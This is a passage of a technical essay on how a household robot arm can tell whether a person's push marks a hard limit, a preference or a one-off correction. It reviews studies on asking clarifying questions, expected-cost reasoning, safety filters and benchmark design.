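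The way a system stores a person's words can determine whether they are treated as a constraint or a preference, without anybody noticing. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen, then said or typed what they thought. Their comments ran from 4 to 226 words. Language models turned each comment into a default setting, if-then exceptions and a reason for each, then turned those into decision trees for the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it announces what it is doing.

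Two experts traced all 42 inferred rules into the finished trees and found none missing or distorted, which is a good result for the translation step. It doesn't show that the rules were what people meant, although the participants reviewed their own rules and mostly agreed with them. It also doesn't show whether the system can tell hard rules from soft ones, because the system doesn't label rules that way. A decision tree doesn't weigh goals against each other, so if a comment leads to "keep a large distance when approaching from the side", the robot keeps a large distance even when the person would gladly have given some of it up for speed. Shankar and colleagues' system therefore turns a spoken preference into a fixed rule, while QuickLAP turns a spoken limit into a weight that other goals can outweigh.

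A robot that has to tell constraints from preferences needs a separate label for each spoken rule, marking it as a constraint, a preference or "not known yet." The recorded reasons could help the robot choose the label. "Because my thesis is on it" suggests a constraint, while "because it makes me jumpy" could indicate either. Shankar and colleagues use the reasons to infer what a person needs, and report that turning comments directly into rules caused severe logical errors in pilot tests.

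The method was also much less tiring than the usual alternative, choosing between pairs of settings. Participants took a little over six minutes to comment, but in half an hour of choosing they completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons. A short questionnaire took about four minutes, but somebody has to write a new one for each robot and situation.

### What to ask about

If the woman says nothing, or says something vague, the robot can ask. Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about using a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then requests new demonstrations.

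They tested this with 12 people who guided a Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. The robot asked for help with no explanation, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the feature. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths that the learned reward function picked, on a scale where the best and worst available paths are 1 apart. Naming the feature improved the paths by 0.021. Asking with no explanation made them worse by 0.018, and showing a path made them worse by 0.016.

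These small differences depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it treated the new demonstrations as informative about that feature and the old ones as uninformative about it. Without that weighting, the demonstrations from the same condition made results worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from the robot linking the replies to the feature it had named, and less from people giving better demonstrations.

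That could be useful after a push, because once the robot has asked about the laptop, it can treat the person's next push as a correction to its distance from the laptop alone and leave the other weights unchanged. But people who heard a feature named became less careful about the others, so someone showing the robot how far to stay from the laptop may let the mug tip.

Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people liked the named feature best, five liked seeing the path, and two wanted no explanation. Those who liked seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to repair. A screen could show the path and name the feature at once. The robot always named the right feature, and participants knew in advance that all four features mattered, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature.

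More demonstrations also can't show whether a rule is absolute, because she would only repeat her first correction. To find out, the robot has to ask her about exceptions.

Current models might not ask open-ended questions. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) gave six open vision-language models pictures of a simulated arm that had failed a task, and let each model either name the cause or ask a person one question. In the two models whose questions they analysed most closely, none of the questions were open-ended. Most asked for confirmation of a cause the model already favoured, and at most 14 per cent concerned the cause it was least sure of. A robot that already favours the preference explanation would likewise ask, "Would you like me to go wider?" A person who pushed it because of a constraint would also say yes, so the answer wouldn't show which kind of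 correction it was.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The first condition is that the answer would change what the robot does. Franzese, Celemin and Kober built this into a robot that learns from a single demonstration (*Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, 2020). Someone shows it how to reach a cup standing on a coaster. As long as the cup stays there, it makes no difference which of the two was the goal, and the robot doesn't ask. When somebody moves the cup off the coaster, the two possible goals are in different places, so the robot moves towards the more likely one and asks whether it is right.

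The person can answer yes or no, push the arm in the right direction, or move the gripper to the right place. A "no" removes only the goal the robot had picked. A push also removes every goal in the opposite direction. Moving the gripper identifies the right goal at once but takes more effort. In a user study, asking in this way reduced the workload compared with a system that didn't ask.

After a push, the robot needs to know before its next ordinary run whether the correction applied only to that run. It can wait to ask whether the person was setting a limit or expressing a preference until a shortcut that goes against the correction would be worth taking. Franzese and colleagues' robot asks by moving towards its best guess and taking the absence of a push as a yes. That is fine when the worst outcome is a cucumber held over the apple crate, but it would be a mistake if the robot's path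 crossed a keyboard.

The second condition is that the answer is worth the effort. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a score for this, which they call clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A hypothetical robot that does the right thing on 60 per cent of its steps without asking has a U of 0.60. If it asks on one step in four and accuracy rises to 80 per cent, U is 0.80/1.25 = 0.64, so asking is worthwhile. If it asks on every step and reaches 95 per cent, U is 0.95/2 = 0.475. A robot that asks on every step can never score above 0.5, so one that is already right more than half the time should not ask that often.

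He and colleagues used the score in tests with simulated people in simulated homes, with 12 steps a day over several days. A language model that had seen examples of when to ask gave accurate help but asked the most questions. Systems trained to decide when to ask also did well, with fewer questions. Their robots store the answers, so one question about a standing rule can prevent repeated mistakes. If a robot would get the mug's route wrong on 6 mornings out of 30 without asking, its score is 0.80. If one question on the first morning prevents all six mistakes, the score rises to 30/31, or 0.97.

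He and colleagues acknowledge that the score gives every question the same weight, and as they use it, every mistake has the same weight too. A robot that carries coffee over the laptop on 2 runs in 100 scores 0.98. One that asks on those two runs and gets everything right scores 100/102, which is also 0.98, though a household would not consider the two equal. Pathak and Krishna weight mistakes separately. When a wrong repair counts as ten retries more than a right one and a question counts as three, their robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is right less than about 59 per cent of the time.

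Their models didn't follow this rule. Three of the six asked every time, whether the penalty for a question equaled one retry or ten, and the models' stated confidence didn't usefully predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties rather than on the model's confidence.

A robot should also check its own records before interrupting anyone. Four of the six models could not diagnose the simulated arm's dropped objects better than a fixed guess from the pictures, but they could once they received its force readings as ten lines of text. For the mug, the robot should check the camera footage from the moment of the push.

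### Three questions about the mug

The robot could ask her whether the rule always holds, whether it holds when she is in a hurry, or whether it was only about that moment. The table compares the three questions, using invented chances that she gives the answer shown. The last two columns show how much the robot can expect to learn from each question in two scenes, measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss. In the first scene nothing was near the arm, so the robot starts from the 30, 65 and 6 per cent given above. In the second, somebody's hand was in the path, so it starts from 11 per cent for a limit, 26 for a preference and 63 for a one-off correction.

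| Question | Answer | If a limit | If a preference | If a one-off | Bits, nothing near the arm | Bits, hand in the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I always keep the mug clear of the laptop?" | Yes | 95% | 80% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| "If you were running late, could I take it over the laptop?" | No | 95% | 30% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| "Was that only because of something just then?" | Yes | 5% | 15% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.48 |

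"Always" is a poor word to use in the question when nothing was near the arm, though it comes naturally. Most people with a preference will say yes, because that is true on most days. "Always" helps only to rule out a passing event, and the question about the moment does that slightly better.

Of the three questions, only the one about haste helps much to tell a limit from a preference. A "no" raises the probability of a limit from 30 to 58 per cent, and a "yes" lowers it to 3 per cent. The question is a verbal trade-off test, so it works best if the robot asks it on a morning when she really is late and includes the actual time saved, for example "It would save you about 20 seconds".

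### Understanding the answer

Pathak and Krishna also studied what happens after a model asks a question. A script answered, giving the true cause 80 per cent of the time, a vague reply 15 per cent of the time and a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. At first the script named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options. With this wording, the four models analysed in this part were right on 70 to 81 per cent of the tasks on which they had asked, about as often as the script gave the true cause.

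They then repeated the test with the same answers in more ordinary language. "That one is heavier than it looks" is close to the listed cause, but people often just describe what they saw, such as the object slipping out of the robot's fingers. With descriptions like this, one model's accuracy fell from 0.788 to 0.538 and another's from 0.771 to 0.480, while the other two held roughly steady. When the reply was that only half of the object was visible, models gave the cause as a wrong name for the object in the instruction.

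Pathak and Krishna tested open models with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They did not test the strongest models, which may well do better. The answers were also scripted, with one reply to each question. Live speech would probably be harder, because people hedge, correct themselves and answer a slightly different question from the one asked.

The woman at the table is unlikely to answer with "limit" or "preference". If the robot asks whether its arm may cross the laptop when she is late, she might say "my thesis is on that thing", which most people would hear as a no, or "I suppose, if you must", a yes she could regret. The robot can reduce the risk by offering answers itself, such as "never, only when you're late, or was it just for now?" She is then more likely to reply in words it can match. The list needs a fourth option, "something else", because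 she may have pushed the arm away for another reason, such as the smell of the coffee.

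## Acting before the meaning is clear

Asking the woman at the table what she meant takes several seconds, and she may not answer. Meanwhile, her hand is on the robot's arm and the mug is full. The robot has to choose a motion immediately, and before the next run it has to decide what to store about the push, if anything. It will sometimes misread her, so the best choice depends on how much harm each misreading would do.

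### What each misreading does

When a robot stores a limit as a preference, the mistake causes no trouble until something outweighs that preference. In Lindner and colleagues' work, for example, the penalized car tried to drive through the vehicles blocking its road, and nothing in the earlier runs had indicated that it would.

A robot that stores a preference as a hard limit can rule out good plans. For *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2024), Li, Jiao and colleagues built a set of simulated household chores, each with a default preference. When unloading a car, the preference is to put everything in the same container, which they say greatly reduces the number of workable plans. They chose each preference so that at least one plan would satisfy it, but in a real household a preference may be impossible to satisfy. If the container were full, a robot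 that had stored this preference as a limit would have to leave the last bag in the car.

Several limits together can leave no path. Suppose the woman's push has set a limit of 20 cm from her laptop, and her son's push has set one of 25 cm from his model aeroplane. If the two objects are 40 cm apart, the arm can't pass between them, although either limit alone would leave room. SemanticSafe, the baseline in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that invented constraints, had a similar problem. It stored them all as barriers, which together could leave no permitted command. When it fed a simulated person who was watching television, it kept all the rules 54 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for a system that treated some of them as soft. The two systems also represented the scene differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the soft rules alone.

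If a robot stores a one-off correction as a constraint or a preference, its later behaviour changes for no reason. The closest experiments involve pushes that the robot's features couldn't explain. In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, people pushed a robot to keep a cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. With a fixed confidence in its features, it changed its weight on distance to the table instead, and its motion began to oscillate.

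Such a mistake can be hard to undo. In simulations for *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), Pathak and Krishna had scripted users take turns correcting a robot, then removed one of them. That user had taught the robot to go through a particular gap in a wall, which the others all opposed. As the robot kept training with the others, the habit shrank to 15 per cent of its original size and stayed there, because the training kept reusing the old corrections. When Pathak and Krishna deleted those corrections, the habit shrank to 2 per cent.

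### The expected cost of one push

The three mistakes don't do equal harm. Here are some invented costs, each covering a year of use:

| What the robot stores | She meant a limit | She meant a preference | She meant a one-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| A preference | 100 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose she pushed with nobody near the arm, so the robot uses the probabilities worked out earlier, about 30 per cent for a limit, 65 for a preference and 6 for the third reading. The expected loss is 0.65 × 3 + 0.06 × 5, or about 2.2, if it stores a limit, and 0.30 × 100 + 0.06 × 2, or about 30, if it stores a preference. The robot should store a limit, even though a preference is about twice as likely.

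The result holds for much weaker evidence. If she didn't mean a limit, storing one costs 3 more than storing a preference, whichever of the other two readings is right. If she did, it saves 100. With p as the probability of a limit, storing a limit is therefore better when

3(1 − p) < 100p

which means p above 3/103, or about 2.9 per cent. Even when somebody's hand was in the way, the probability of a limit was 11 per cent. Ignoring the push altogether would be no better than storing a preference, because it also misses the limit.

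### The expected cost of forty pushes

This reasoning is correct for one push, but it fails as a rule for every push. Suppose the household makes 40 pushes in a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of marking a limit, 65 per cent of expressing a preference and 30 per cent of being a one-off. The expected loss is 3.45 per push, or 138 in total, if the robot stores them all as limits, and 5.6 per push, or 224 in total, if it stores them all as preferences. Storing them as limits looks better again, although only about two of the 40 pushes mark a real limit.

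Those sums count the cost of each limit separately. Suppose any two stored limits have a 2 per cent chance of together blocking the arm's path at some point in the year, and a stuck arm costs 50. Each pair then adds an expected cost of 1. Forty limits make 780 pairs, so the total rises from 138 to 918, four times the cost of storing preferences.

The threshold should therefore rise with the number of limits already stored. If n limits are stored, a new one adds n to the expected loss, so it is worth storing only when p is above (3 + n)/103. With 20 limits stored, the threshold is 22 per cent. Once the robot has three limits, a push with a 5 per cent chance of marking a limit doesn't justify storing another.

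Counting conflicts by pairs is a simplification, because constraints in different rooms never conflict and three constraints can block a path that any two would leave open. Still, Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) also say in *ElastiQP* that each added constraint creates more chances for momentary conflict.

False limits also last, because nobody has a reason to complain about them. If the arm wrongly crosses the laptop, the woman sees it and can push again, but a needless detour looks like caution, and she may never learn that the arm is following a rule she didn't make.

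### Give way now, store provisionally

The robot can give way to a push at once, within the limits its designer set, without first settling what the push means. It can leave its stored rules alone until the push is over. Shared control, where a person and a robot trade the lead, is an old precedent for this. Li and colleagues point out in their work on sequences of pushes that shared control lets a person correct the robot's motion for the moment without changing its long-term behavior.

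After the push, the robot can store a provisional limit and ask about it within a day. At the costs above, one day of a possibly false limit costs about 0.01. If a question costs 1 and her answers are reliable, the total for the 40 pushes is about 41, compared with 224 if the robot treats them all as preferences and 918 if it treats them all as permanent limits. Asking has the lowest total cost as long as a question costs less than about 5.5. Few of the provisional limits would be active at the same time, so they would rarely conflict.

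If she never answers, the robot shouldn't delete the limit when it expires. Doing so would discard limits that reflect real constraints, for an expected loss of 5 per push, nearly as high as if it had stored pushes as preferences from the start. It could instead turn the limit into a strong preference and ask again before any job that would override it.

Expiry works only if the robot can remove what it learned. Pathak and Krishna logged every correction and training update, then tried to remove one user's influence by repeating the training without that user. When users had taken over completely, repeating the remaining sessions in their original order matched the intended result to within the random variation in training. Mixing all the remaining data into a single round of training did not match it, because the order of the sessions mattered.

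No removal method worked when users had only nudged the robot. If a nudge moves the robot's action 30 per cent of the way towards the user's choice, the recorded action is still 70 per cent the robot's own, including whatever earlier users taught it. Even after the careful replay, the robot was 1.5 to 1.7 times as far from the one it should have matched as random variation would explain. A push on an arm that yields only partly is closer to a nudge than to a takeover. The users were scripts, so real households might differ, but the reason nudges are hard to remove doesn't depend on who gives them.

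A rule is easier to delete from a list than from a neural network's weights. The closest example is *Learning to Forget* (2026), which describes a robot that keeps a numbered list of rules in plain English. When its user gives feedback, a language model adds, changes or removes rules and copies the unrelated ones unchanged. These rules govern what the robot remembers, such as when it saw the medicine, not how it moves. The same format would suit provisional limits, each recorded with the date of the push, who made it and what was near the arm.

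The language model's instruction to merge very similar rules without making them too general would need care. An over-general rule for memories wastes some storage, but merging the movement rules "no hot drinks over the laptop" and "no wet sponge over the laptop" into "nothing near the laptop" would create a limit nobody asked for.

### Which rule gives way first

Even a careful robot will have some rules that conflict, and unless its controller has a set order for which rules to break first, it may have no command to send. Morton and colleagues report that solvers that treat every rule as unbreakable returned nothing usable when rules conflicted. One could take more than 90 milliseconds to report the failure, but the controller needs a new command every millisecond.

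E²-CARE, the caregiving system in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, shows one way to set the order. The designers fix its hard rules in advance, such as the joint limits and the minimum distance from people. A language model proposes the soft ones from the task, the scene and what the user has said she prefers, for example that the arm shouldn't block her view of the television. At each step the safety filter picks the command u that minimizes

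‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

Here u_cmd is the command issued by the robot's skill, and each sᵢ is the slack on one soft rule, the amount by which the filter lets the command break that rule. Hard rules have no slack. If the arm can't both keep the view clear and stay a safe distance from a visitor, the filter keeps the distance and lets the arm block the view.

In simulations covering 130 homes, the system succeeded in about 95 per cent of tasks on its main arm. It followed all its rules 66 to 96 per cent of the time, doing worst on the two bathing tasks. The user study had only five participants, aged 20 to 26, in each scenario. They compared the system only with a version that had no such rules, so the system's higher ratings don't show that this ordering is better than another.

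The formula can make the filter break a soft rule even when no other rule conflicts with it. Suppose a soft rule lets the mug approach the laptop at up to 10 cm per second, and the skill commands 30. Minimizing (u − 30)² + (u − 10)² gives 20, so the mug exceeds the limit by half the difference between the two speeds. This happens because the squared penalty is very small for small breaches. If the penalty were instead 50 for each centimetre per second over the limit, the best speed would be 10.

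*ElastiQP* applies the exact penalty described earlier to every rule except the laws of motion. Morton and colleagues tested it on recorded control problems for a humanoid robot, after making one rule impossible to keep. Their solver broke only that rule, while two solvers with squared penalties broke 28 and 29 rules.

A larger penalty alone still doesn't guarantee that a designer's rule takes priority. A designer's rule with a penalty of 1,000 would give way to 20 conflicting learned rules with penalties of 60 each, because their penalties total 1,200. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) instead solves the rules in order of priority, so the controller considers lower rules only among the commands that satisfy the higher ones. No number of learned rules can then override a designer's rule. The paper describes slack as suitable for limits that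 can tolerate a small breach, such as one on kinetic energy, where the exact maximum is hard to define.

E²-CARE turns everything the user says into a soft rule, so she cannot set a limit. If she has confirmed that coffee must never cross her laptop, that rule needs its own level, below the designer's limits and above every preference. The arm would then arrive late, or put the mug down and stop, rather than cross the laptop. It would still cross if that were the only way to keep hot coffee off a child, an exception she would presumably want even if she had said "never".

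### When the push is wrong

The woman can also be mistaken. She might push the mug away from her laptop and towards a toddler standing behind the arm, where she can't see him. The minimum distance from people should still apply, so the arm should move with her hand until it reaches that distance and then stop.

She also needs to know why the arm stopped. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) studies a way to signal a limit through touch. A person steers a drone with a stylus that can push back. A safety filter computes a safe command, and the difference between that command and the person's own becomes a force on the stylus. The drone still follows the person's command. An arm could similarly stiffen as her push moves it towards a limit, but unlike the drone, it should stop at the limit.

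Their method also learns each operator's preferences for the warning force. After a flight, the operator replays the recording and makes the force stronger or weaker at a few moments. For each type of obstacle, the method then adjusts the two numbers in the filter that set how early and how strongly the force begins, but it doesn't change the minimum clearance. On one recorded session, this cut the mean squared mismatch with the operator's wishes by 23 per cent. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third. The force was the only protection, so nothing then warned the operator of the third obstacle.

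The robot also has to decide whether to learn from a push that may be wrong. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, treat this as a choice between accepting a correction, rejecting it, inspecting the world and asking the person. Each option has an expected loss:

- accepting: (1 − π) × the loss from accepting a wrong correction
- rejecting: π × the loss from rejecting a right one
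- inspecting or asking: the cost of doing so, plus the loss from any doubt that remains

Here π is the probability that the correction is right. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user says that the saltshaker is in a particular cabinet. If π is 0.5 and each error has a loss of 1, accepting and rejecting the correction both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet, finds no saltshaker and rejects the correction.

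Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the route it was pushed onto is good. Taking a route past the toddler would mean a loss of 100. Ignoring a good push would mean a loss of about 30, the expected loss from missing a limit, as worked out above. Accepting the push then has an expected loss of 10, and rejecting it has one of 27. If a look through the camera adds a loss of only 0.2 and would show whether the route is good, the robot should look before it stores anything. If the camera can't see behind the arm, the robot should ask.

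Checking helped in the experiments. One version of the system estimated π from where objects usually are and decided at once, and it made 32 mistakes in 308 cases. The full version used the same estimates but could also inspect or ask, and it made 4. A version that trusted every answer got 7.6 per cent of its decisions wrong when the simulated users were unreliable. It is unclear whether inspecting adds anything to asking, because a version that could only ask did about as well on most cases.

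The tests ran in a text-only simulation with scripted users. Each correction was a claim about where an object was, which the robot could check by looking. "Never over my laptop" states what she wants, and no camera can show that she is wrong about that. The method suits the part of a push that depends on facts, such as whether the space she is steering towards is clear.

### What belongs in the safety filter

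Adding a learned limit to the safety filter, which works under any controller, can weaken the limits already there. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a system of filters stays safe as long as every filter has a permitted command. If a limit fails, some robot must have had no permitted command beforehand, because following one would have kept the limit intact. The only possible reason is that the robot's rules excluded each other, which can happen when a new limit conflicts with the old ones.

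In the kitchen, the arm might be between the laptop and the model aeroplane when the toddler runs up. It has to back away to keep its distance from him, but two learned limits forbid that. If the filter gives those limits the same priority as the one that protects him, no command satisfies all three.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

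A filter that learns also changes what the manufacturer has to prove. According to the European Parliament, a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. The EU regulation that requires this becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a 2023 guide by the safety equipment company Pilz. It may not cover some household appliances, but the same reasoning applies to a robot arm in a kitchen.

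The filter should therefore hold only the designer's limits, and learned rules should go in a separate list that the planner uses. The planner can enforce a confirmed limit as strictly as the filter would, by never planning a path across the laptop. But the household can read the list and delete rules from it, and the filter keeps working when two learned rules conflict.

A push can still affect how the arm approaches a limit. If the person prefers a slower approach, the robot can halve the speeds from the earlier example, so that a mug 40 cm from the forbidden zone may move toward it at no more than 20 cm per second. The permitted speed still falls to zero at the edge, so the limit stays where the designer put it.

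## Testing whether corrections were read correctly

A household can read the robot's list of learned rules, but the list doesn't show whether the rules are right. If one entry is "limit: no coffee over the laptop", somebody has to find out whether the woman at the table meant that when she pushed the robot. Many studies of corrections avoid this problem by telling participants what to want.

### Asking her why she pushed

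The most direct check is to ask the person right after she pushes the robot and withhold her answer from the robot. The first question should be open, such as "Why did you push it?" The experimenter can then offer the three readings and "something else". If the person sees the list first, she will probably pick whichever reason fits best.

When asked why they corrected a robot, people often describe what they saw. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants explained after each scenario why they had stepped in. One said, "The robot was stuck near a wall." This explains what prompted the participant to step in, but not whether they would ever accept a robot being stuck there. So if someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the experimenter also has to ask whether they would have let it cross the laptop if they had been late.

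A person asked why she pushed the robot may give a wrong answer. She may not know, or she may invent a neater reason, and the question itself could change how she pushes next time. One check is to show her a recording the next day and ask again. If her answer changes for one push in ten, and she hasn't changed her mind, at least one of the two answers is wrong for each of those pushes. At least 5 per cent of all her answers are then wrong, so a robot that always knew what she meant would score at most 95 per cent on average against them.

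Outside observers can give a second opinion. *FLUID* (2026) labels each time a human instructor stepped in to help someone with a task, and links it to the remark, action or state that triggered it. An intervention is "necessary" if the user would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information, and "optional" if the user would have managed alone. It is "excluded" if it is irrelevant to the task or depends on knowledge that nobody could get from the shared view, the conversation or the task itself. Observers using such a scheme could spot a cat in front of the arm. But they can't replace the person's own account, because a fact such as the laptop holding the only copy of a thesis would be excluded.

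Five searches of arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that labels physical corrections as limits, preferences or one-off reactions. The closest match is Song and colleagues' data, but its five classes describe what the robot should do next, not why the person pushed it.

We can also judge a reading by how accurate its predictions are. Wang and Fitzgerald scored their rankings this way because nobody can observe a person's values directly. In the mug example, a reading would be right if it predicted which later paths the person accepts.

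An experimenter can also create the reason for a correction, as economists do in laboratory markets. Some participants would lose their whole fee if the mug ever crossed the laptop, which gives them a limit. Others would lose a little for each crossing and a little for each second of delay, which gives them a preference. To prompt a one-off correction, an assistant would reach across the table without warning. People protecting a fee may push more deliberately than people protecting a thesis, but this method produces enough limits to study. If only one natural push in 20 marks a limit, collecting 60 limits takes about 1,200 pushes. A kitchen study is unlikely to collect data on that scale, although driving research has done so. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 15,659 clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems.

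### Four scenes after one push

Suppose the woman pushes the arm away while a colleague is reaching for a pen beside the laptop. The robot then does the job in four scenes, with no further corrections. The three readings predict different paths:

| Scene | If she meant a limit | If she meant a preference | If it was a one-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, with the hand there again | Goes wide | Goes wide | Goes wide to avoid the hand |
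| Laptop moved to the other end of the table, no hand | Goes wide round the laptop's new place | Goes wide round the laptop's new place | Takes the direct path |
| Original layout, no hand, but the detour is now costly | Goes wide and arrives late, or stops | Crosses the laptop | Takes the direct path over the laptop |
| Original layout, no hand, ordinary day | Goes wide | Goes wide | Takes the direct path |

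The first scene shows only that the robot learned something. In the second, a robot that memorized a path will go around the laptop's old spot and carry the coffee over the laptop. The third runs the trade-off test at the highest cost the robot is likely to meet. The fourth is the same as the first except that the hand is missing, so it gives the clearest evidence about one-off corrections.

The experimenter should restore the robot's memory to its state just after the push before each scene, so that one scene doesn't affect the next. The laptop should be broken. The woman should also see the possible paths for each scene on a screen and choose between them. If she said "never" but chooses the crossing when she is late, her choice is better evidence of what she will accept, and the mismatch is worth recording.

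If each prediction is scored separately, a robot that stored every push as a preference would match 9 of the 12 predictions in the table without distinguishing between kinds of push, and one that stored every push as a limit would match 8. A fairer rule gives credit for a push only if the robot behaves correctly in all four scenes. Each of these robots would then be right for one of the three kinds of push.

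### Show, correct, generalize

*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) uses a design that covers the first two scenes. A robot arm packed an object into a container that already held two reference objects. In the "show" run, the arm put the object in a preset place. In the "correct" run, the participant corrected the placement in the same layout. The experimenters then moved the reference objects, and in the "generalize" run the arm had to apply the correction to the new layout by itself.

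Twelve participants gave corrections on three tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects. Each person did so both by speaking to a voice agent and by directing a remote expert who steered the arm. Kotapati and colleagues scored each placement from 0 to 1 and counted the two methods as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 0.10.

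| Task | Voice agent and expert, just after the correction | Expert's correction, after rearranging | Voice agent's correction, after rearranging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Equivalence not shown | No significant change | No significant change |
| Compactness | Equivalent | Higher score | Higher score |
| Grouping | Equivalent | No significant change | Lower score |

Grouping suffered because the robot stored "group it with Object 2" as a direction and a distance, which didn't always preserve the grouping once the objects had moved. A rule about a laptop could fail in the same way if the robot stored it as "20 cm to the left".

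The compactness scores rose although nobody had corrected the robot again, and Kotapati and colleagues attribute this to the new arrangement. The score depends on the area of the triangle formed by the three objects, so objects in a straight line, which have an area of zero, score a perfect 1 however far apart they are. Loose packing could also lower the score even when the person had asked for it. A test of corrections should therefore score the robot against what each person wanted.

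The study also doesn't show that a robot can recognize a limit. Of the three tasks, protection is the most like a limit, but the voice system received the category of each correction in advance, and the robot stored all three kinds in the same format. No scene made a rule burdensome to follow or removed a temporary event, and nobody pushed the arm. With only 12 participants, a moderate drop could also have been reported as "no significant change."

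Participants were more satisfied with what the robot learned about protection when they used the voice agent (p < 0.01), but protection was the only task where the study couldn't show that the agent matched the expert. Satisfaction ratings are worth collecting, but they can't replace checking where the robot put things.

### What the benchmarks leave out

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a standard test of personalized robots, with 312 simulated tasks. It scores task success separately from preference satisfaction, which is worth copying. Without preference training, the best model tested completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks that came with a preference about motion, but its satisfaction score was only 24.4 per cent. That is a quarter of its success rate, and a quarter is the lowest mark above zero for a completed task, so the model probably barely followed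 the preferences in the tasks it completed.

Training on demonstrations raised the satisfaction score across all types of preference to 82.5 per cent, but the score fell to 28.4 per cent in layouts the model hadn't seen. This drop is the strongest reason to include the rearranged scene in any test, since testing only in familiar layouts would miss it.

The benchmark excludes inference from interaction history, signals other than language, and preferences that change. The robot receives each preference in words, so a model could get a perfect score even if nobody had pushed the robot.

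Its scoring would also penalize a robot for respecting a limit. Completing the task takes priority over a conflicting preference, and satisfying the preference counts only if the task succeeds. An arm that put the mug down because it couldn't reach the table without crossing the laptop would score zero. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks about it.

Tests of text-based assistants have developed faster. In June 2026, the survey *Always-On Agents* reported that no preference benchmark gave an agent credit for correctly declining to apply a preference it once held. Since then, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has tested whether an assistant applies a preference only to the people and contexts it belongs to, and whether it uses the current version after an update. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, as the fourth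 scene does for the mug.

Assistants still make this kind of mistake. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), an assistant that kept notes in files carried a setting from one context into the other in 26.9 per cent of the paired tests. For example, a user asked it to do one task at a time in a personal session, and it did the same at work, where she wanted something else. The assistants' actions were also harder to get right than their replies. A robot test should likewise measure the path of the arm, even if the robot can describe its rule correctly.

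### Weighing the errors

Suppose two robots each interpret 100 pushes, made up of 20 limits, 60 preferences and 20 one-off corrections. These invented results show the first robot's count, then the second's:

| What she meant | Stored as a limit | Stored as a preference | Stored as a one-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 14 / 19 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Preference | 2 / 18 | 58 / 40 | 0 / 2 |
| One-off | 0 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 18 / 16 |

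The first robot is right 90 times and the second 75 times, but the first robot's mistakes add up to a penalty of 610 and the second's to 175. These totals use the invented penalties from earlier (100 for a missed limit, 3 for a preference stored as a limit, 5 for a one-off stored as a limit, and 2 for a one-off stored as a preference), plus a penalty of 2 for a preference the robot forgets.

That comparison assumes the pushes come from 100 different homes. If they all come from one home, the limits can block each other, and the earlier penalty of 1 for each pair of limits applies. The second robot has stored 40 limits, so its total rises to 955. The first has stored 16, so its total is 730, which now makes it the better robot. A test report should therefore include how many limits the robot holds in each home, as well as how often it was wrong.

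It should also give the counts. The first robot's six missed limits are 30 per cent of all the limits but only 9 per cent of the pushes it stored as preferences, and either figure could be reported as its "error rate". Mistakes are also hard to trace without counts, as with the rates from Wang and colleagues that didn't match their number of corrections.

If the robot gives probabilities, the test should check whether they are calibrated, meaning that readings it holds with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure groups pushes by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Even a small average gap, such as the 4 percentage points for Song and colleagues' network, can matter for limits. At the costs above, the threshold for storing a first limit is about 3 per cent, so a robot that estimates 2 per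 cent when the true probability is 6 per cent will fail to store a limit it should store. The test therefore needs a separate calibration check on the pushes that the robot thinks are very unlikely to be limits.

### After a month

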